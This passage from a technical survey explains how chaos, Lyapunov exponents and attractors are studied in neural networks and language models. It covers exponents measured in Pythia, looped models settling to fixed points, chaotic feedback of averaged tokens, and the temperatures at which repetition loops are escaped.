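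For tanh units with no constant term, the transition is at σ² = 1. Below this value the signal dies out and z approaches zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, so χ equals σ². In the one-unit network, zero also stops being stable at a weight of 1.

Schoenholz and colleagues (2016) showed that the depth over which a signal survives becomes infinite at the transition. This depth is about 1/|ln χ| layers, or 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 100 for χ = 0.99. A deep network can therefore learn only if its initial weights put it near this "edge of chaos". Later work also kept all the singular values of the input–output Jacobian close to one, which Farid notes made it possible to train convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

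Residual (skip) connections make the transition less abrupt. Jaca and colleagues cite earlier work in which these connections replaced exponential growth or decay with much slower polynomial changes. In transformers, attention also makes each token's change depend on the other tokens. Farid reports that Cowsik and colleagues (2024) therefore treated the tokens as interacting particles, tracked the geometry of the whole group from layer to layer, and derived conditions on the initial weights under which deep transformers can be trained.

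These results concern untrained networks. Farid also describes work by Storm and colleagues (2023), who studied trained classifiers and found narrow ridges of high finite-time exponents in the space of inputs. The ridges separated the classes, so small changes grew most where they could alter the answer, much as they did near zero in the one-unit network.

### How training changes the layers of Pythia

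Farid measured finite-time exponents in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, using eleven checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter model and six of the 160-million-parameter model. For eight prompts, each cut to 16 tokens, Farid treated each layer as a map of the full residual stream and estimated the map's largest stretching factor by power iteration. This method repeatedly applies the map's Jacobian and its transpose to a vector until the vector turns towards the direction the map stretches most.

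Farid corrected for the growth of the residual-stream vectors by subtracting the logarithm of that growth from the logarithm of each layer's stretching factor, which gives a relative exponent. The whole-stack exponent doesn't include this correction.

| Before → after training | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Pythia-160M, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of single layers | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
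| Whole-stack exponent, per layer | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

Training made individual layers much more sensitive, and their exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint. The relative exponent of the smaller model's last layer first dropped, from 0.53 to 0.22 after 128 steps. Later in training, all the layers expanded small changes more than before. However, the exponent of that model's whole stack settled between 1.11 and 1.18 within the first 3 per cent of training.

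The two measures differ because the layers stretch different directions. Coherence is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching divided by the sum of the logarithms for the single layers. It equals one when each layer's most-stretched output lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. With an exponent of 1.1 per layer, six layers stretch the most sensitive direction by a factor of e^6.6, or about 735. With perfect alignment, the same layers would stretch it by a factor on the order of 100 million.

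The figure of 735 includes the growth of the residual stream. Farid's averages imply that, relative to the length of the vectors, all the layers of the trained 70M model together stretch its most sensitive direction only about three to ten times, compared with about seven before training. Training therefore greatly increased the relative sensitivity of single layers without clearly increasing that of the whole model. However, both models are small, and a few very large activations may dominate the lengths.

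### Sensitive directions and converging prompts

Chytas and Singh propose that prompts about one concept could draw together. This is compatible with layers stretching small changes, because the exponent describes only the most sensitive direction. In Pythia-70M, 16 tokens with 512 numbers each make 8,192 dimensions, so a random push of length one typically has a component of about 1/90 along any given direction. A 735-fold stretch along that direction increases the component to about eight. Two prompts about *Harry Potter* could differ mainly in directions that the layers shrink.

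The vectors for two prompts can move further apart while pointing in more similar directions. If the distance between them triples while both become ten times longer, the angle between them shrinks to about a third. The Jacobian describes only tiny changes, and differently worded prompts are further apart than that. A direct test would measure how much of the difference between real prompts on one subject lies in the directions the Jacobian stretches most.

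### Normalisation and exponents near zero

An exponent over many steps is easier to interpret when a model repeats the same layer. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) studied networks that repeatedly apply one attention layer. At each step, the network adds the original input and the output of attention to its state, then normalises each token vector. They trained these networks mainly to solve Sudoku puzzles, with 16 repetitions, and varied the size of the steps and weights.

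Only networks with normalisation reached high accuracy, and their exponents were concentrated around zero. The successful ones had a largest exponent of about 0.1, so a small change grew about fivefold over 16 repetitions. Other networks had symmetric weights, so each update lowered an energy, as in a Hopfield network. These had negative exponents and were less accurate, so forcing the state to converge didn't help with this task.

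Tomihari and Karakida also proved a limit on how much one step can stretch a change:

largest stretch ≤ (γ/R)(1 + η‖J‖)

Here η is the step size, ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which attention can stretch a change, R is the length of the shortest token vector before normalisation, and γ is the largest learned rescaling factor. If ‖J‖ = 9 and η = γ = 1, then R = 10 is enough to rule out growth. Normalisation limits growth because it divides by the vector's length, so when attention makes the vectors longer, it also increases the divisor.

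The experiments don't establish that an exponent near zero causes high accuracy, because normalisation could produce both. Comparing normalised networks of equal size but with different exponents would be a better test. The networks had no feed-forward blocks, no information about word order, and no mask to stop tokens attending to later ones, so the value of 0.1 may not apply to ordinary language models.

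### What happens to a small change during generation

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in generated text. They used a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and had it always output the most likely token. They added a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the prompt's token vectors, which disturbed the starting state without changing any words. They compared the generated text and hidden states with those of other runs.

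They also calculated how each component of a layer affects a small change, and found qualitatively the same behaviour in Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

- **Feed-forward blocks** stretch some directions at every layer. Averaged over all directions, they also amplify changes everywhere except in the first few layers.
- **Attention** stretches some directions at every layer too, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. With fixed attention weights it only mixes changes from different tokens, but a change can also alter the weights and so determine which tokens the model draws on.
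- **Normalisation** removes the part of a change that points along the vector itself and divides the rest by the vector's size.
- **Residual connections** carry the change forward unchanged.

The stretching factors of single components don't show how much a whole layer amplifies a change. If the typical entry of a residual-stream vector is 20, normalisation shrinks a change 20-fold before it reaches the feed-forward block. If the block then stretches it tenfold, the result is only half the size of the original change, and the residual connection adds the two together. It is therefore more informative to track small changes through complete layers. In this test, the changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones.

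The distance between the two runs' hidden states did not grow at a steady exponential rate from token to token. In about 90 per cent of pairs, both runs first produced identical text, and during this stretch the distance sometimes shrank, giving a negative finite-time exponent. Then one token differed and became part of the input for every later step, so the distance grew quickly before levelling off. An exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues use the number of tokens before the first difference instead of an overall exponent.

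They also varied how many recent tokens attention could reach, using pushes of length 0.0001:

| Tokens within reach of attention | Result |
|---|---|
| One | No divergence, because nothing passes between positions |
| Very few | Almost immediate divergence |
| Intermediate number | No divergence, because identical new tokens replace the disturbed prompt |
| Many | Divergence after a delay |

This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward. With intermediate windows, the runs stayed together once attention could no longer reach the disturbed prompt, which shows that the disturbance did not sustain itself.

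Rounding errors could have affected when the runs diverged. Jaca and colleagues write that a push should exceed the rounding noise, which they put at about 0.0005 in the model's activations, but their pushes were slightly smaller. Repeating the experiment at higher numerical precision would show how much the timing depends on rounding.

### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) defines a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for a change that enters at layer m and leaves at layer n. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the change's final size to its initial size, divided by the number of layers, n − m. This is essentially a finite-time exponent for one chosen change, with no search for the direction that grows most. A second version measures growth per generated token instead of per layer.

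Their demonstration used the sentence "Cats are animals" in a Qwen2 model with 40 layers. They changed one number in one token's vector by 0.01, or by 1 per cent of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. They labelled a coordinate "divergent" if its change after the next layer was larger than the original change. Coordinates were mostly convergent in early layers, but many were divergent in later ones.

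This labelling can miss growth. Suppose a push of size 1 becomes a change of 0.1 in each of the model's 5,120 coordinates. Every coordinate is labelled convergent, but the whole change has grown to a length of about 7.2. The demonstration also covers only one sentence and single-layer steps, so it doesn't show exponential growth over many layers.

A second experiment tested whether small changes damage the model's reasoning. At every layer, Li and colleagues set the activations with the smallest absolute values to zero, then asked the model 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Removing 5 per cent of the activations lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent. They regard this as the sensitivity to initial conditions found in chaotic systems. But the experiment changes activations at each of the model's 40 layers, so the errors could add up even if none of them grows. Adding random noise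 of the same total size at only one layer, then measuring its effect on activations at later layers, would show whether a single error grows.

### Is text generation chaotic?

In the strict definition of a Lyapunov exponent, the initial change shrinks toward zero before the number of steps grows. This order matters for greedy decoding because a change too small to close the logit gap between the top token and the runner-up leaves the choice the same. In any finite run without exact ties, a small enough initial change therefore never alters a token.

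The hidden states may also be unable to diverge exponentially while the text stays the same. In a transformer, a change moves up a layer each time it passes to a later position, so in a model with L layers it can take at most L such steps, however long the text becomes. If each layer stretches a change by a factor of at most c√N, where N is the number of tokens and c is a constant, all the layers together stretch it by at most (c√N)^L. The exponent per token is then at most L ln(c√N)/N, which approaches zero as the text gets longer. Jaca and colleagues measured this square-root growth for attention. If it also holds for whole layers and longer texts, greedy generation has no positive exponent in the strict sense.

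A real disturbance has a finite size and eventually changes a token, which makes greedy generation unpredictable in practice. Researchers could tell whether near-ties or chaotic growth caused the change by measuring the time to the first different token for disturbances of many sizes. Suppose the logit gap between the top two tokens is below 1 at 5 per cent of steps, and that all gaps in that range are equally common. A disturbance that narrows the gap by 0.01 then takes about 2,000 steps on average to change a token, and one ten times smaller takes about 20,000. In a chaotic system with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 per step, making the disturbance ten times smaller would delay the separation by only about 23 steps.

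Jaca and colleagues offer the shape of the trajectories as further evidence. They estimated a correlation dimension from how the number of pairs of states within a distance ε grows with ε. If the number grows in proportion to ε², the dimension is 2. The first layer's states behaved like random vectors, while the last layer's had a much lower dimension, which the researchers consider consistent with chaos. But a long random walk in many dimensions has a correlation dimension of 2, so a low value doesn't establish that the motion is chaotic or even deterministic. The estimate also depended on the choice of distance, and the researchers treat it only as a sign of structure.

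When sampling is random, researchers can give two runs the same random numbers so that they don't diverge by chance. A small difference in probabilities then only occasionally changes a token. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted the pattern that Jaca and colleagues had seen in the last layer. Farid writes that nobody has yet measured the exponent that would describe how fast an early error grows over later tokens.

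A model that feeds back continuous vectors instead of chosen tokens can be chaotic in the ordinary sense. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a run with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step in which the most probable tokens still repeat in a cycle of seven. A model can therefore produce repetitive text while its internal states are chaotic. Unpredictable text can also arise without chaotic internal states, when the most probable tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

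### Using exponents for control

So far, researchers have used this analysis mainly to design and train networks. The order-to-chaos theory helps them choose initial weights. Tomihari and Karakida added a training penalty that keeps the largest singular value of each attention weight matrix close to one, which limits how much the network can amplify a change. This penalty improved accuracy on Sudoku, especially in a network built from interacting oscillators. A different penalty, which pushed the weights towards symmetry so that updates would lower an energy function, reduced accuracy.

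Applications to finished language models are still proposals. Li and colleagues suggest that "chaos control" could balance creativity and reliability, but don't test a method. Farid asks whether coherence between layers predicts how well a model withstands disturbances or how successfully researchers can edit it.

Power iteration might also help with steering, since it finds the most amplified direction for a particular prompt. But a large effect may not be the one the user wants. A push along that direction could change the final state a great deal without changing the top token, or it could change the text in an unrelated way. A test of such pushes should therefore compare them with an ordinary steering vector of equal length and count how often each produces the intended text. It should also include pushes timed to steps with a small logit gap, because finding those steps requires only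 the model's scores, not a Jacobian.

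## Attractors in models that feed back their internal states

Looped language models, and models that read an average of their own predicted tokens, come closest to meeting the strict definition of an attractor, because they apply one rule to a state of fixed size for as many steps as the experimenter chooses. A computer-assisted proof has shown that attractors exist in one such system.

### From equilibrium models to looped language models

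Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, use a fixed point as the result of the computation. For an input x, the model looks for a state z* that satisfies z* = F(z*; x), where F is a block of layers. It doesn't matter how the computer finds z*, so training doesn't need to store the path that led there. The effect of the weights θ on the fixed point is

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹B = B + JB + J²B + …

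where J is the block's Jacobian with respect to the state and B is its derivative with respect to the weights. The series converges if all eigenvalues of J lie inside the unit circle. If J simply halves every change, the term from ten passes back contributes only about a thousandth as much as the first. As *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* points out, this gradient destabilises training if used from the start, when the model doesn't yet have a stable fixed point.

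*Solve the Loop* (2026) returns to this idea with "Attractor Models", which make a first guess at the output and refine it until another pass barely changes it. This stopping rule finds an approximate fixed point, but it doesn't test whether nearby states return to that point, which is what would make it an attractor.

Most looped language models instead repeat their block a set number of times. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from Geiping and colleagues (2025), encodes the text with two layers, repeats a block of four layers, and turns the result into token scores with two more. The loop starts from random vectors, and the block also receives the encoded text at each pass (input injection).

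Geiping and colleagues noticed that not every token's state settles at a fixed point. Some states circle through the same region ("orbits"), and others drift steadily in one direction ("sliders").

### How often the states settle

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares four models. One of them, Retrofitted Llama, is an ordinary Llama model that other researchers converted by training its middle layers to run repeatedly.

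| Model | Layers in the loop | Passes in training | Input injection | Reached a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama 1B | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

In tests on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, each model ran for 128 passes. The distance between each layer's output and its value at the last pass fell quickly in three models, but Ouro's state kept drifting. The change in Ouro's state from one pass to the next did become small, but small steps alone are not enough to show that a state is converging. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit.

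For Huginn and Retrofitted Llama, Blayney and colleagues also classified every token in the GSM8K test set. They calculated the cosine between a token's state after each pass and its state after the final pass. If the cosine was at least 0.95 for at least 90 per cent of the passes, they counted the token as having reached a fixed point. Otherwise they removed any steady trend and looked for a regular oscillation. A swing of at least 0.05 with at least two full cycles counted as an orbit. If there was no orbit, a steady rise of at least 0.05 over the run counted as a slider.

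In Huginn, the result depended on the text placed before the problem:

| Text before the problem | Tokens without a fixed point | Problems with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| One sentence about helping with mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

The long description, or persona, is the one Geiping and colleagues used when they plotted orbits. It made exceptions seven times as common, and almost all of them were orbits. Padding had a smaller effect, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation. In Retrofitted Llama, the rate of exceptions rounded to zero with every prompt.

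The figure of 0.02 per cent counts only large orbits and drifts, because the definition of settling is generous. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so a state counts as settled even if it circles forever within 18 degrees of its final direction or changes only in length. Blayney and colleagues chose their thresholds by inspecting the trajectories and warn that the exact values depend on those thresholds. With other settings, exceptions were still rare and still more common after the long persona.

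Most of the fixed points are probably attractors for their particular prompt. The loop starts from random vectors, and rounding errors disturb it at every pass, so the state would be unlikely to stay at an unstable fixed point for so long. These experiments didn't test this directly by displacing a settled state to see whether it returned.

### What makes a loop settle

Input injection seems to be important. In randomly initialised models with 12 layers, leaving it out made every tested design unstable, while including it produced stable fixed points with most types of normalisation. The type used in Ouro was an exception. Blayney and colleagues explain the pattern by writing one pass as

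x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + R

where e is the encoded text, A determines how much of the old state carries over, and R is everything else the block computes. Without injection, A is the identity and the whole old state carries over. With injection, the largest eigenvalue of A was 0.48 in Retrofitted Llama, so without R, less than a thousandth of the starting state would remain after ten passes. R can change this result, so the equation explains the tendency to settle but doesn't guarantee it.

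A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models with at most 16 passes, replacing A with a single number, ρ. With ρ = 1, the state vectors kept growing, and the model predicted text worse when it ran for more passes than in training. With ρ = 0.25, both the vectors and the predictions remained steady. The models otherwise had the same design and training, so this is good evidence that stability lets a model run for more passes than in training without its predictions getting worse.

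Training also affects whether fixed points form. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* compares models trained with five passes. Running 64 passes raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 25 per cent when training had sent the error signal back through all five passes, but by at most 2 per cent when it had sent the signal back through only the last two.

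### What the fixed points do for the computation

When the state stops changing from pass to pass, each layer receives the same input every time, so its attention pattern stops changing too. The layers still do different things. In Retrofitted Llama, the state moves through six positions during a pass and returns to the first. This resembles a limit cycle, but each of the six moves follows a different rule, and the state is a fixed point of the block as a whole.

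Each pass through Retrofitted Llama or Parcae also resembles a pass through a comparable ordinary model, with similar changes from layer to layer in how widely attention spreads over the text. Huginn's state also settles, but its passes don't show this resemblance. Its state gains information useful for multiple-choice questions for about ten passes and then levels off, so most of the gain comes before the state reaches the fixed point.

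Knowing that a model's state settles can also help save memory, although this doesn't change what the model writes. A looped model normally stores separate attention data for every earlier token at every pass. If the tokens' states have settled, the data from the last pass should be enough. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* cites an experiment in which this shortcut barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse. In the paper's own models with 1.6 billion parameters, the shortcut reduced accuracy from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent after training at a fixed depth. For models trained at varying depths, it changed the average score over several tasks by at most 0.4 points.

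### Convergence and correct answers

A model's internal state can settle on a wrong answer. Most of the evidence comes from small puzzle solvers such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly refine an internal state until it decodes to a solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes "false" fixed points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, where the state lingers at a wrong solution and sometimes never leaves.

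*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) comes closest to the strict test for an attractor. One Tiny Recursive Model failed to solve 4,320 Sudoku puzzles, and in 239 of these failures its state ended near a fixed point with a wrong answer. The researchers displaced these states and ran the model further. They checked separately whether the answer stayed the same and whether the state returned to its old neighbourhood, because many states can decode to the same grid. Wrong answers could survive large displacements. But the 239 cases were only 5.5 per cent of the failures, so wrong fixed points can't explain most of this model's errors. In some of the other failures, the state might have been cycling or drifting slowly.

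Researchers disagree about whether displacing the state helps. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that pushing the state in a random direction usually disrupts the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, so it varies the puzzle's labels or the model's weights instead. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds random noise to the state of the smaller Tiny Recursive Model at each step and reports that this frees it from wrong basins. *Resample the Answer* (2026) divides that smaller model's state into an answer part and a reasoning part, and describes the evidence on which part should receive noise as mixed.

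Noise also gives a model more than one attempt, and more attempts find more solutions even if there are no basins to escape. A fair comparison would give an undisturbed model the same number of attempts from different starting states. The comparison would also need a way to choose among the results, which is easy in Sudoku, where a program can check a grid, but much harder for most questions people ask a language model.

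In models that answer questions, answers that settle early are more often correct. *SanSi* (2026) tested a looped decision model over eight passes. Its answer never changed on 56.7 per cent of questions, and 82.2 per cent of these answers were right. The later an answer settled, the less often it was right. This could just reflect difficulty, because easy questions tend to get quick, correct answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) had the same problem when it predicted correctness from hidden states early in a model's reasoning. On one set of questions, the prediction scored 0.758, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a second set, token confidence combined with simple facts about each question did as well as the hidden states.

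A model can also answer correctly without converging. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) trains models to predict from the long-run distribution of the states they visit. In some settings, these models often failed to reach a fixed point but still gave stable and accurate predictions. A fixed point therefore shows that further passes won't change the answer, but judging whether the answer is correct takes other evidence.

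### Feeding back an average of tokens

A model can also feed back its output in continuous form. In the preprint *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Timothy Jones gives a model a fixed prompt followed by one vector, x, in place of a token. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token. Jones then replaces x with the average of all the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities, and runs the model again with the same prompt. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model he studied most closely, x consists of 896 numbers.

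The derivative of this map determines whether small differences grow:

DF = (1/T) · Σ · J

- **J, the network Jacobian,** describes how much the network's final hidden state changes when x changes.
- **Σ, the embedding covariance,** describes how widely the token vectors spread around their average when each counts according to its probability. It is large when several tokens with different vectors compete, because a small change in their scores then moves the average a long way. It is almost zero when one token has nearly all the probability.
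- **1/T, the inverse temperature,** magnifies differences between scores when the temperature T is low.

In this form, the formula applies to models that use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. For other models, the formula needs a covariance between the two sets of vectors.

Temperature has two opposing effects on Σ/T. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, their vectors are a distance of 1 apart, and one token's logit is 1 higher than the other's. Then Σ/T along the line between them equals p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the token with the higher logit. This is about 0.0005 at T = 0.1, 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.025 at T = 10. At low temperature that token has nearly all the probability, and at high temperature the logits hardly affect the average of the vectors. If the logits are exactly equal, p stays at one half and Σ/T keeps rising as T falls.

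This fits the results of Jones's four long scans without steering, in which all the chaotic temperatures lay between about 0.6 and 1.9, with periodic behaviour at many temperatures in between. Jones also proved that at a high enough temperature the map brings any two states closer together, so every start leads to the same fixed point. But for this model the proof applies only above a temperature of at least 2,700, so it doesn't cover the temperatures people use.

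The more complicated behaviour requires the network itself. If x passed straight to the output, the map would be the update rule of a modern Hopfield network. Each step would lower an energy function, as in Hopfield's original model, so the state could not cycle or move chaotically.

### Steering between repetition and chaos

Jones changed the map by adding a steering vector, the difference between the model's average internal states on eight philosophical sentences and on eight neutral ones. He added it at a middle layer, at every position, with a strength of up to 12 per cent of a typical residual-stream vector. Across the many combinations of strength and temperature he tested, the model sometimes settled into a loop such as "is it is it" and sometimes never repeated.

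In one detailed scan, 30 per cent of the combinations met Jones's criterion for chaos, which was a positive finite-time Lyapunov exponent and no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. About three quarters of a random sample of these were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. The rest had become periodic, so some of the chaos was a long transient. Chaos also appeared in other Qwen2.5 models and in OLMo-2 and Llama-3 models, at sizes up to 72 billion parameters.

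The meaning of the steering vector had little to do with whether runs became chaotic. On a shared grid, the philosophical direction made 6.8 per cent of combinations chaotic, while three random directions of the same length gave 7.6, 8.3 and 12.5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, steering mainly changed which tokens compete. At the same temperature, the output stage amplified small relative changes about 13 times as much per step in chaotic runs as in nearly unsteered ones, while the network's own amplification was almost the same. A similar analysis of a 7-billion-parameter model did not clearly show this effect.

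Two attractors can exist at the same settings. At one steering strength and temperature, a run from the usual start moved irregularly between paragraphs beginning "The question" and "The existence", while a run that started in the "is it" loop stayed there. Increasing the steering strength and then reducing it again might therefore not bring back the original text.

### Forecasts and proofs

At one temperature, the "is it" loop disappears when the steering strength rises above 0.0628. At this point it meets an unstable loop and both vanish, an event called a fold. Just beyond the fold, the state still moves slowly through the region where the loop used to be, which is the kind of ghost that Sussillo and Barak described in recurrent networks. Once per repetition of the former loop, its position u along the slowest direction changes by

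u′ = u + aε + bu²

where ε is the distance beyond the fold, and a and b come from the network's derivatives, with no fitting. A long passage takes about π/√(abε) repetitions, so it lasts twice as long at a quarter of the distance. After allowing for the limited length of the region, the equation predicted 71 repetitions at ε = 0.00001 and 14 at ε = 0.0001. Both matched the network exactly.

Jones then made 48 forecasts at four new folds before running the test trajectories. A formula that treats the steps as a smooth flow came within one repetition in 42 of them. Both stages still failed their preset criterion, which required every forecast to succeed. In the first stage, Jones's main forecast applied the equation step by step and succeeded in 23 of 24 cases, while the smooth formula succeeded in all 24. He made the smooth formula the main forecast for the second stage, where it succeeded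 in 18 of 24. All six misses came from one fold, where the formula was wrong by 3 to 5 per cent. These forecasts are unusually precise for predictions about a whole transformer, but they cover only how long the state stays near a vanished loop.

Jones also proved that three periodic orbits exist and attract nearby states, which makes them attractors in the strict sense. The proofs cover the complete network with its stored weights and use interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks a guaranteed range for every number instead of a rounded value. One orbit has a period of eight steps. The other two, with periods of two and three, coexist at the same settings. For this pair, the proofs guarantee attraction only within radii of about 10⁻²⁰⁵ and 10⁻²¹¹, though ordinary simulations suggest that the basins are much larger. Jones has not proved that the chaotic runs stay chaotic forever.

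Chaotic runs are also hard to reproduce. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when the batch of requests changes, which changes the last digits of the results. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.3 per step, a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1 per cent in about 107 steps. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each, changing only the batch layout. The most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic cases and 7 of the periodic ones. When the layout stayed the same, every pair of runs was identical to the last digit.

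These runs used 64-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the states separated within one or two steps in almost every run, including the periodic ones. An attractor can therefore keep rounding differences from separating the states only if those differences are small enough.

The effect on useful answers is less clear. Jones tested Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds back averaged tokens while the context grows. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 21 per cent of 256 GSM8K problems. Feeding back only the most probable token gave a similar figure, 17.6 per cent, so averaging was probably not the main cause. In three reasoning models, nearly all the changes occurred on problems where the model reached its length limit.

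The map differs from ordinary generation because its prompt is fixed and it retains only one averaged token. Even small changes towards ordinary generation alter its dynamics. When Qwen2.5-7B received its last 8 or 16 averaged tokens, it was chaotic at more than four fifths of the temperatures tested, compared with one third for a single token. Near the smallest tested distance from a fold, replacing the exact average with one based on eight sampled tokens shortened the slow phases from 120 steps to about 8. Jones's forecasts therefore need new tests before they can be applied to ordinary text.

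## Repetition loops and paraphrase cycles in generated text

During ordinary generation, a language model can get stuck repeating the same phrase until it reaches its length limit, much as Jones's averaged tokens got stuck in the "is it" loop. Similarly, a model that repeatedly paraphrases its own output can end up alternating between two versions. Researchers can precisely calculate the chance of leaving a repetition loop, so loops are a good test of whether understanding the dynamics helps control the text.

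### How loops sustain themselves

Farid, and Chen and Wang (2026) in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, both credit Holtzman and colleagues (2019) with documenting repetition in text from greedy and low-temperature decoding. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling as a remedy, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Xu and colleagues (2022) then measured how loops reinforce themselves, finding that the more often a sentence already appears in the context, the more likely it is to be repeated. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes models that still produce dozens or hundreds of repeated tokens once a loop begins.

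Farid studied loops in the smallest GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. Each model continued 40 short prompts for 320 tokens using greedy decoding, and 37 of each model's runs ended in a loop. The median loop length was 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia. One GPT-2 run repeated the ten-token sentence "He was a man of great wealth and power."

### The escape law

While a loop continues, every token in the context is known in advance, so a single run of the model gives all the scores needed to calculate the chance of leaving the loop at any sampling temperature.

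If another token's logit is Δ below that of the loop's next token, then at temperature T it is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely as the loop token. Let S be the sum of these ratios over all the other tokens. The model leaves the loop at this step with probability S/(1 + S). At low temperature, S is small and comes almost entirely from the closest competitor, so this probability is about e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is that competitor's logit gap.

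A loop of k tokens offers k chances to leave in each cycle. If p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of staying at each step, the chance of leaving during one cycle is

r = 1 − p₁p₂…p_k ≈ m e^(−Δ/T)

where Δ is now the smallest gap in the cycle and m is the number of exits that have this gap. Chemists know the same formula as the Arrhenius law for reaction rates, and physicists use it for a particle that random noise knocks out of a valley. The gap corresponds to the height of the barrier and the temperature to the strength of the noise.

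In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 3.63 in the twentieth cycle of a loop. For a single exit, the chance of leaving in that cycle is e^(−3.63/0.5), or about 0.0007, at T = 0.5, and about 0.011 at T = 0.8. The same calculation for earlier cycles, using S/(1 + S), shows how quickly escape becomes harder:

| Cycle | Median smallest gap | Chance per exit, T = 0.5 | Chance per exit, T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
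| 2 | 0.36 | 33% | 39% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.07% | 1.1% |

Real loops have many possible exit tokens. At temperatures around 0.5, the many unlikely ones together add a good deal to the chance of leaving. The single-exit formula omits them, so it overestimates the temperature needed to leave a GPT-2 loop by a median of 37 per cent.

Farid checked the law by plotting the logarithm of r against 1/T for each loop and comparing the slope with the measured gap. The slope and the gap had a correlation of 0.997 and a median difference of 6 to 7 per cent. This agreement mostly confirms the algebra, because temperature only divides the model's scores. The size of the gap and its growth from cycle to cycle depend on the model, so they have to be measured.

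### Gaps that deepen and level off

In all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid compared, and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops, the smallest gap was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second. The later figures need care because the median for the twentieth cycle comes from unusually short loops. A loop can complete 20 cycles in 320 tokens only if it is at most 16 tokens long.

How the gap grows determines whether a loop can last forever. If it grew by a constant amount per cycle, the chance of leaving would shrink so fast that the model might never leave, whatever the temperature. If it levels off, the chance of leaving in each cycle stays above some positive number, so the model is certain to leave eventually. If it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the cycle number, the model can stay in the loop forever only below a certain temperature.

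A curve that levels off fitted the gaps best in most loops (21 of 36 in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia). The median final gaps were 4.2 and 3.6 respectively, and the time constant was three to four cycles. The hidden states also settled. In GPT-2, the median distance between a state and the state one period earlier fell from 51 per cent of a typical state's length in the first cycle to 1.3 per cent in the twelfth. It then stayed near 1 per cent because the context was still growing. The model computes its scores from these states, so their convergence explains why the gaps level off.

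Even when escape is certain in the long run, it may take longer than the text lasts. If each cycle has the same small chance r of ending the loop, the probability of surviving N cycles is about e^(−rN). This equals one half when rN = ln 2, which gives a temperature of

T = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

Longer texts therefore make escape possible at lower temperatures, but the effect is weak because N appears inside a logarithm. In GPT-2, the median temperature that gave a 50% chance of escape fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The formula fits this decline well, but only with a gap of 7.0 and about 40,000 equally likely exits. These values represent the combined effect of many exits with different gaps.

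Larger models had deeper loops. Farid compared four Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order:

| Parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap after levelling off | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Temperature for an even chance of lasting 16 cycles | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

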